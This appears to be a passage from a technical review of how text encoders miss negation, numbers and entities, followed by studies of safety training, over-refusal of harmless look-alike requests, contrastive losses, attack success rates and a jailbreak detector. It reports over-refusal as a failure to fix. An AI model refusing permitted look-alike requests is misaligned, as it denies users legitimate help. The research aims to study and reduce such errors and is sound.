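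The last row is the most relevant to subclasses because it replaces a narrow category with a broader one, but it does not test whether an encoder can tell a penguin from a robin. Li and colleagues also kept only edited sentences that another model classified with high confidence as contradicting the original. This favours replacements with an obvious effect, such as changing "Penguins can't fly", which is true, to "Birds can't fly", which is false.

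Both tests may also make encoders look more sensitive than they are. Some edited sentences are garbled, especially after role swaps, so an encoder could score them lower for reasons unrelated to the intended change.

### The effect of shared wording

Negation was among the hardest edits in the English test but the easiest for most encoders in the multilingual one. A likely reason is that shared wording raises similarity scores in the English test, where a negated sentence repeats almost every word of the original, while a paraphrase may repeat few. In the multilingual test, the anchor is in another language, so neither English sentence has that advantage.

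*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example in which wording outweighs meaning. One encoder gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.88 to a paraphrase and 0.96 to its negation. Across eight recent encoders, a sentence was closer to a near-equivalent than to its negation 77% of the time. For pairs that people had rated only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

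*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates wording from meaning with 80 pairs of texts in which agreements and reversals overlap equally in wording with the original. Each encoder's score is the probability that it rates an agreement as more similar to the original than a reversal, so 0.5 is chance. With naturally written pairs, where reversals repeat most of the original's words and agreements repeat few, the score was at most 0.04 in every comparison. With matched wording, nine encoder set-ups scored between 0.44 and 0.815. The two best scored 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases with the same high overlap. Some encoders therefore represent reversal much better than ordinary tests suggest, although each of these comparisons used only ten pairs of each kind.

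Deployed systems still have to handle natural wording. Frias tested a working safeguard that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, which it did when their similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 harmful changes, including the reversal from "withhold" to "administer", which had a similarity of 0.96. The threshold was too low, since every change scored at least 0.83, but even the best threshold, chosen using the test answers, gave a balanced accuracy of only 57%. The encoder handled changed quantities and the weakening of "must" to "should" even worse than negation.

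### Numbers and specific things

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text encoders capture differences between numbers. A typical question is which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200, and the two candidate answers differ only in the ratio they give, 220 or 180. Thirteen encoders averaged 54% accuracy over 1,000 questions and 18 number formats, where guessing gives 50%. The unsupervised SimCSE encoder stayed between 50% and 53% in every format. The largest Qwen3 encoder ranged from 51% to 71% across formats and did best on numbers written like "8 percentage".

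Most encoders improved when the researchers removed the financial context and asked only which number is above 200. Sentences about a shareholder's stake had cosine similarities close to 1 when their numbers differed by one, but the numbers alone were less similar. The shared context makes up most of the embedding, so the number has little effect on the similarity.

Encoders have similar trouble with specific people, places and objects. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls this entity blindness. An encoder often captures that the answer must be a location but retrieves the wrong one. This resembles the dog and breed example, with "location" as the class and individual places as its subclasses.

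*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* tests embedding models on CapRetrieval, a set of 404 short queries and 3,024 image captions in Chinese. Annotators labelled every query-caption pair, so few relevant captions are left unmarked. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant captions appear nearer the top of the first ten results, and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 66.5 |
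| BGE, 0.1 billion parameters | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8 billion | 84.6 |
| GTE, 7 billion | 86.6 |
| People, on a tenth of the queries | 97.8 |

The wrong results were often close in meaning to the query. A search for "purple flower" returned purple butterflies, and a search for "subway" ranked high-speed train tickets above subway stations. On queries for a single entity, keyword matching beat the small BGE encoder 40% of the time and lost 28%, but it did much worse on queries with complex conditions.

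### Remedies and their costs

The table gives results for three remedies. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Remedy | Test of small differences | Before and after | General test | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic triples | NevIR, search with negation | 8.1 → 40.6 | MTEB retrieval | 43.1 → 35.8 |
| Reweighted dimensions | Paraphrase against negation | 77.3 → 81.9 | Correlation with human similarity ratings | 86.6 → 85.7 |
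| Keyword queries | CapRetrieval | 78.9 → 91.8 | Product search | 64.6 → 60.2 |

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to create the synthetic triples in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. The anchor might be "I will go to school", the positive a hedged version with "probably", and the negative a negated version. Each NevIR item has two queries and two documents, and the encoder must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. An encoder that ignores negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries, which explains why the original score of 8.1% is below chance.

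The fine-tuned encoder's average score on MTEB, a broad set of embedding tests, fell by less than two points, but its retrieval score fell by seven. The new negations seem to have caused the drop in retrieval. In a separate comparison on fewer datasets, training on the hedged sentences without the negations left retrieval unchanged at about 49, while training on the negations without the hedges cut it to 31.

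Cao's method leaves the encoder unchanged. For each dimension, it calculates how much that dimension favours paraphrases over negations on average, $\bar v_k$, with the largest value scaled to 1. It then multiplies coordinate $k$ by a weight proportional to

$$e^{a\bar v_k}$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment. On SemAntoNeg, a harder three-choice test that combines negations with antonyms, weights learned from 200 examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%. Weights learned from simple negations added only about two points there, so the adjustment has to suit the task. The original embedding remains available for other uses.

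The keyword remedy trains the encoder on queries for individual objects and details as well as queries that summarise the caption. It made a 0.1-billion-parameter encoder better on CapRetrieval than any of the larger ones, but lowered its score on product search by more than four points and on video search by nearly five. For example, in a search for the Chinese edition of the second season of *Alone*, an encoder trained on keywords could respond to "Season 2" and "Chinese" but give too little weight to the programme's name. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* calls this conflict the granularity dilemma. It may come from the training data, since the generated keywords do not indicate which details matter most.

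Hard negatives can reduce retrieval performance even more. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four encoders on questions and answers, with and without hard negatives that changed a negation, the word order or a spatial relation. Adding the hard negatives lowered scores on NanoBEIR, a general search benchmark, by 8% to 9% for three small encoders and by 40% for the fourth. The similarity of these near misses fell clearly for negations and spatial changes, but less convincingly for word order.

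The experiment's design may explain some of this decline. The positive in each near-miss example was an exact copy of the anchor, so the encoder could not learn from these examples to match different wordings of the same meaning. They also made up about a fifth of the training set, and training time was fixed.

Another approach keeps one vector for every token. MaxSim scores a query with $m$ tokens against a document by finding the best match for each query token:

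$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos(q_i, c_j)$$

Here $q_i$ and $c_j$ are the token vectors of the query and the document. MaxSim improved the ranking of ordinary search results but gave near misses almost the same score as exact matches. For example, every word in "the dog bit the man" has a match in "the man bit the dog". A small transformer that received all the pairwise token similarities, including their positions, separated near misses from exact matches much better. Ralev and colleagues used it only to re-score the top 100 results, so it did not harm the first search, but it adds computation for every result it checks.

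### A negation that similarity does not use

These failures might mean that the embeddings lack the information, or that cosine similarity does not use it. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities in the image-and-text model CLIP. For many objects, they compared the embedding of a phrase with that of its negation. The difference between the two embeddings pointed in a similar direction across objects, with an average cosine of 0.62, and that direction favoured images without the object.

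CLIP ranked images almost identically for "a dog" and "no dog". For queries of the form "no X", an image without X scored higher than one with X only 11% of the time. The embedding encoded the negation, but the word "dog" influenced the score much more.

Suppose the embedding of "no dog" is (0.8, 0.6), where the first coordinate stands for dogs and the second for their absence. By dot product, an image of a dog at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and an image without one at (0, 1) scores 0.6, so the query wrongly ranks the dog first. Doubling the query's second coordinate changes the scores to 0.8 and 1.2, which puts the image without a dog first. Alshehri and colleagues did something similar in CLIP by amplifying the part of the embedding that the object's name does not account for. Accuracy on negated queries rose from 12% to about 66%.

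Amplification did not help with queries such as "neither umbrella nor person", because the remaining part of the embedding favoured images that contained the objects. Strengthening it therefore made the ranking worse.

Five versions of CLIP fine-tuned on negation or word order still scored 9% to 19% on "no X". A simpler method, which used CLIP to estimate the probability that the object is present and subtracted it from one, scored 89%. A fuller version raised accuracy on a multiple-choice negation test from 27% to 65% and preserved ordinary retrieval performance, but it works only on queries already broken down into objects and logical operators.

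Audio-and-text models also represent negation weakly. In one model tested in *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a concept changed the text embedding only 12% as much as replacing the concept.

### Absent or hidden in text encoders

Cao's result for negation in text agrees with the CLIP study. Multiplying existing coordinates cannot add information, so the gain from 59% to 74% must come from distinctions that the embeddings already contained. Training with synthetic triples or hard negatives cannot show whether the original embeddings contained these distinctions, because it changes the encoder.

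For word order, Ralev and colleagues draw on a proof by Kang, Song and colleagues about CLIP-like encoders. The proof implies that an embedding that stays close to everything a text mentions tends toward a sum of the vectors for those things. If the embedding were exactly a sum of fixed word vectors, the two sentences about the dog and the man would have identical embeddings, and no classifier could recover who bit whom. The role-swap scores suggest that real encoders keep some of this information, although garbled sentences may explain part of their success.

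The number test cannot separate the two possibilities, because an embedding could record 220 and 180 accurately without placing 220 closer to "above 200". Deng and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the number, but their adjusted R² scores all exceed 1, which can happen when embeddings have more dimensions than there are test examples. If the probe's test set had 300 answers, reversing the adjustment gives an ordinary R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for 11 of the 13 encoders, where 1 is perfect prediction. By this estimate, most embeddings record a number's approximate size. But the largest Qwen3 encoder has an estimated R² of 0.75, so its typical error is half the standard deviation of the numbers, which may be too large to tell 180 from 220.

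Evidence about specific entities is even more limited. The search errors on CapRetrieval show which captions ranked first, but the study did not include a probe trained on the unchanged embeddings to check whether they distinguish a subway from a high-speed train.

### A limit set by the number of dimensions

Search can fail even when every document has a distinct embedding. Suppose ten documents lie on a circle, and each query returns the two closest. Those two are always neighbours on the circle, so queries can return only 10 of the 45 possible pairs. No query can return the first and third documents together, however accurately each embedding describes its document.

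Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, use results from learning theory to show that any given number of dimensions limits how many different sets of $k$ documents queries can return. To test this, they built LIMIT, a dataset of very simple queries, and even leading encoders failed on it. Better training can make better use of the available dimensions, but raising the limit requires more dimensions or a method that does not rely on a single vector per text.

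## Experiments that separate harmful from harmless requests inside language models

A chatbot may refuse a harmless request because it confuses it with a similar harmful one. Researchers call this over-refusal. For example, "How to kill a python process" is about stopping a computer program, but most of its words could also appear in a question about killing an animal.

Some safety methods train a language model so that its hidden states for harmful requests lie close together and far from those for harmless ones. "Harmful" is then a broad class, as "dog" was for the image networks. Merging its subclasses may be useful, since a model can refuse many kinds of harmful request in much the same way. The practical problem arises when a harmless request that resembles a harmful one is grouped with the harmful requests.

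### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones rose above 20%.

They attribute this to similar gradients. A training step on one prompt changes the response to another roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts' gradients are. In a sample of 25 prompts of each kind, harmful prompts and look-alikes had highly similar gradients, and the similarity stayed fairly stable during fine-tuning. Learning to refuse the harmful prompts therefore also made the model more likely to refuse the look-alikes.

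*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes a similar problem in methods that change hidden states directly. These methods push the states of harmful requests away from their old positions. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones have overlapping states, so training moves both toward refusal. The paper's remedy is to move the states of these look-alikes closer to those of ordinary harmless requests.

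### A loss that pulls harmful states together

In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), Simko, Sachan and colleagues deliberately merge harmful states to make the model give uniform refusals or warnings instead of detailed answers to each harmful request. Their training data contain 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples, each a prompt with a response.

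Let $h_i$ be the original model's hidden state for a harmful example, $h_i'$ the new state during training, and $\mu'$ the average new harmful state in the batch. The harmful part of the loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; d(h_i',\mu') - d(h_i',h_i) + M_h\right)$$

where $d$ is a distance and $M_h$ is a margin. It pulls the new state toward the average and pushes it away from its old position. For a harmless example with old state $b_j$ and new state $b_j'$, the loss is

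$$\max\left(0,\; d(b_j',b_j) - d(b_j',\mu') + M_b\right)$$

which keeps the state near its old position and away from the harmful average. A third term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones. The training uses states from layers 20 to 31, the last 12 layers of Llama 3 8B, and a distance that combines straight-line distance with cosine distance.

This loss has a margin, so it can reach zero without class collapse. Suppose the loss uses only straight-line distance, the harmful average is 10 units from an example's old position, and the margin is 4. Any new position within 3 units of the average is at least 7 units from the old one, so the loss is zero. Different kinds of harmful request could therefore keep different positions inside that region. Simko and colleagues do not report how much the harmful states still varied after training.

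The table compares their method with two earlier ones. Circuit breakers pushes harmful states away from their old positions, and RepBend also pulls them together. The attack columns give the percentage of tested behaviours for which an attack obtained a harmful answer, according to the stricter of two automated judges. The last two columns give accuracy on school mathematics and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

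| Llama 3 8B | Attacks through the prompt | Attacks on internal vectors | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.0 | 90.2 | 75.4 | 63.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.8 | 29.3 | 75.4 | 63.6 |
| RepBend | 6.3 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 60.3 |
| New loss | 0.0 | 12.2 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
| New loss with harder training examples | 2.5 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 63.4 |

The new loss improved safety with little effect on general ability, and pulling the harmful states together seems to have contributed to the safety gain. Attacks on internal vectors succeeded for 22.0% of behaviours when the loss neither pulled harmful states toward their average nor pushed harmless states and that average apart. Adding only the pull reduced this to 7.3%. Adding the push as well gave 12.2%, although the push helped against attacks through the prompt. The tests covered only 41 behaviours, so the last two results differ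 by two cases.

When attacks targeted internal vectors, the other judge found harmful answers for 66% of behaviours under the new loss. Simko and colleagues think this judge often reacts to the opening words even when the rest of the answer is incoherent. On a second model, Mistral 7B, the stricter judge found harmful answers for 34% of behaviours under the new loss and 41% under circuit breakers.

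General tests contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so stable scores on them do not rule out over-refusal. Simko and colleagues report no over-refusal benchmark, and they warn that their models may produce incoherent text after treating a harmless input as harmful. RepBend did this on some mathematics questions. One was about a hunter who killed wolves, but another was about counting insects, so violent words cannot explain all of the failures.

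### Separating look-alikes before safety training

Lu and colleagues add a contrastive stage before ordinary safety training, using 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes. Two prompts from the same group form a positive pair, and two from different groups form a negative pair. They apply the loss at a middle layer (13 in the Qwen models and 15 in Llama 3) and keep the later layers fixed.

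Gradient similarity has a proven upper limit that depends on the similarity of the hidden states. Lowering this limit does not guarantee lower gradient similarity, but the measured similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes did fall substantially.

The next table gives the percentage of look-alikes each model answered, averaged over four benchmarks. It leaves out XSTest because the contrastive stage trained on its prompts. The middle column shows the results when those prompts were added to ordinary safety training instead.

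| Model | Safety training | Look-alikes added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77.5 | 77.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.8 | 81.8 | 91.5 |

Compared with safety training alone, the contrastive stage raised the rate of safe responses to harmful prompts from 72% to 81% in the smallest model and lowered it by one or two points in the others. It also somewhat reduced general ability. Llama 3's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%, and an automated judge preferred its answers to those of the model without the contrastive stage only 46% of the time.

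### Separating look-alikes during safety training

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) first checked whether Llama 2 7B could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. They trained linear probes on the model's hidden states for 200 requests of each kind. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random look-alike, so 0.5 is chance.

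| Layer | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The distinction is clearest at layer 13 and weakens in later layers, but does not disappear. These scores may underestimate the information present, because 400 requests are few for a probe on states with thousands of dimensions.

The method, GOAL, changes safety training in two ways. First, it finds the ten main directions among the gradients that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. It then removes the part of each harmless look-alike's gradient that lies along those directions, so that learning to answer look-alikes interferes less with learning to refuse. Second, it adds a contrastive term that separates harmful requests from look-alikes at the final layer. This term's gradients update only a block of middle layers (12 to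 22 in Llama 2 7B).

The contrastive term is a version of Circle loss, which Lu and colleagues also use. If no negative has a similarity below $-m$, the loss for one request simplifies to

$$\log\left[1+\sum_n e^{\gamma(s_n^2-m^2)}\sum_p e^{\gamma((1-s_p)^2-m^2)}\right]$$

where $s_p$ and $s_n$ are its similarities to positives and negatives, γ is 80 and $m$ is 0.25. The loss is lowest when all positives have similarity 1 and all negatives have similarity 0. Full class collapse therefore minimizes this term, with all harmful requests at one point and all look-alikes at another.

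The pressure to complete the collapse is weak, though. With 64 stored states from each group and the groups at right angles, the loss is 0.17 at full collapse, 0.35 if similarities within each group are 0.9, and 1.72 if they are 0.8. Even full collapse of the final-layer states at the end of requests need not remove the topic from the rest of the model. The model uses each of these states only to predict the first token of the reply, and it draws on earlier layers for later tokens.

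Chen and colleagues trained on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers. The table shows the percentage of look-alikes answered, averaged over five benchmarks: XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard, PHTest, OKTest and CoCoNot. The look-alikes used in training came from the first three benchmarks, but the test used different requests.

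| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Contrastive term only | Gradient change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 71.7 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.9 | 85.5 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 90.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 86.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.7 | 93.8 | Not tested | Not tested | 95.3 |

For the Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on correctly answered examples. The contrastive term alone added only about one point, but it added about three when combined with the gradient change. The newer Qwen3 refused few look-alikes to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

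GOAL did not make these models noticeably less safe. They responded safely to 96% to 98% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, and to at least 98.6% in four other sets. General ability changed little, and the largest drop on any test was about one percentage point. Human raters judged 76.0% of Llama 2 7B's responses to look-alikes both helpful and correct under GOAL, compared with 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

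Lu and colleagues' method performed worse in this comparison than in their own tests. It averaged 86.3% on Llama 2 7B, which was close to ordinary fine-tuning, and 81.4% on Llama 2 13B, which was lower than ordinary fine-tuning. The starting models may explain part of the difference, because these had already received chat and safety training, whereas Lu and colleagues started from base models.

### A detector with several prototypes

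Contrastive training can also be used to train a separate detector, leaving the chatbot unchanged. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) fine-tune a small text encoder so that texts with the same label, harmful or harmless, have more similar representations than texts with different labels. They then cluster each class into 4 to 12 groups and use the centre of each group as a prototype. A new text gets a score based on whether its nearest prototype is harmful or harmless.

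This detector was 94.1% accurate on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and 80.5% accurate on BeaverTails, which contains questions with answers. An ordinary classifier on the same embeddings scored 94.4% and 82.2%, but needed more than three times as many labelled examples.

Using several prototypes allows for differences among harmful texts, but the first stage of training does not reward those differences. Qiu and Li therefore tested a second stage that treats harmful texts from the same cluster as positives and those from different clusters as negatives. They repeated the clustering and training five times. The separation scores below compare a text's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, with 1 being the best possible score.

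| Measure | WildGuardMix, before → after | BeaverTails, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of harmful clusters | 0.22 → 0.89 | 0.12 → 0.72 |
| Separation of harmful from harmless | 0.91 → 0.47 | 0.80 → 0.45 |
| Accuracy of prototype detector | 94.1% → 91.2% | 80.5% → 79.3% |
| Accuracy of ordinary classifier | 94.4% → 92.8% | 82.2% → 81.3% |

The refinement separated the harmful clusters but made detection worse. This resembles the trade-off in the proofs, where more variance within classes leaves less variance between them. The clusters came from the encoder's own embeddings, and Qiu and Li did not check whether they matched categories such as fraud or harassment, so the result does not show that real distinctions between kinds of harm are useless.

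Results on a third dataset, TomGibbs, were mixed. Refinement lowered the prototype detector's accuracy on complete prompts from 93.4% to 89.7%, but raised the ordinary classifier's from 92.4% to 95.3%. When the prototype detector checked conversations turn by turn, its accuracy rose from 63.4% before refinement to 89.3% after. Better clusters may not be the reason for this gain, because the detector had flagged every conversation before refinement and its decision threshold also changed.

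Even after refinement, the detector wrongly flagged 45% of the 160 harmless conversations that contained harmful or toxic vocabulary, but none of the 168 plainly harmless ones.

### A linear-probe test for lost subclasses

These studies mainly measure whether models refuse the right requests, not whether different kinds of harmful or harmless requests remain separable after training. Chen and colleagues probed the boundary between harmful requests and requests that only look harmful before training, but afterwards checked it only by inspecting two-dimensional plots.

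A direct test would need several thousand requests labelled by subcategory, such as fraud, harassment and weapons for harmful requests, and computing, fiction, medical questions and ordinary conversation for harmless ones. Each subcategory should include varied wording, and the probe's test requests should use phrasings that do not appear in its training set. Otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising a few words.

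Researchers would then compare three versions of a model: the original, one with ordinary safety training, and one with the same training plus the contrastive term. They would train three linear probes on the frozen hidden states at every layer. The first would identify the kind of harmful request, the second would identify the kind of harmless request, and the third would separate harmful requests from look-alikes. Probes trained on shuffled labels would give the accuracy expected by chance.

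If the linear probe's accuracy on the narrower kinds fell only in the version trained with the contrastive term, that term would be the likely cause. A nonlinear probe could then show whether the information was still present in a form the linear probe couldn't read. If the linear probe kept working but nearest neighbours by cosine similarity no longer shared a kind, the representations would still contain the distinction, but cosine similarity would no longer reflect it. In either case, a loss that grades similarity within a class might help.

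The third probe would help explain the refusals. If it could still identify look-alikes that the model refuses, the model would contain the necessary information but not use it to determine whether to answer.
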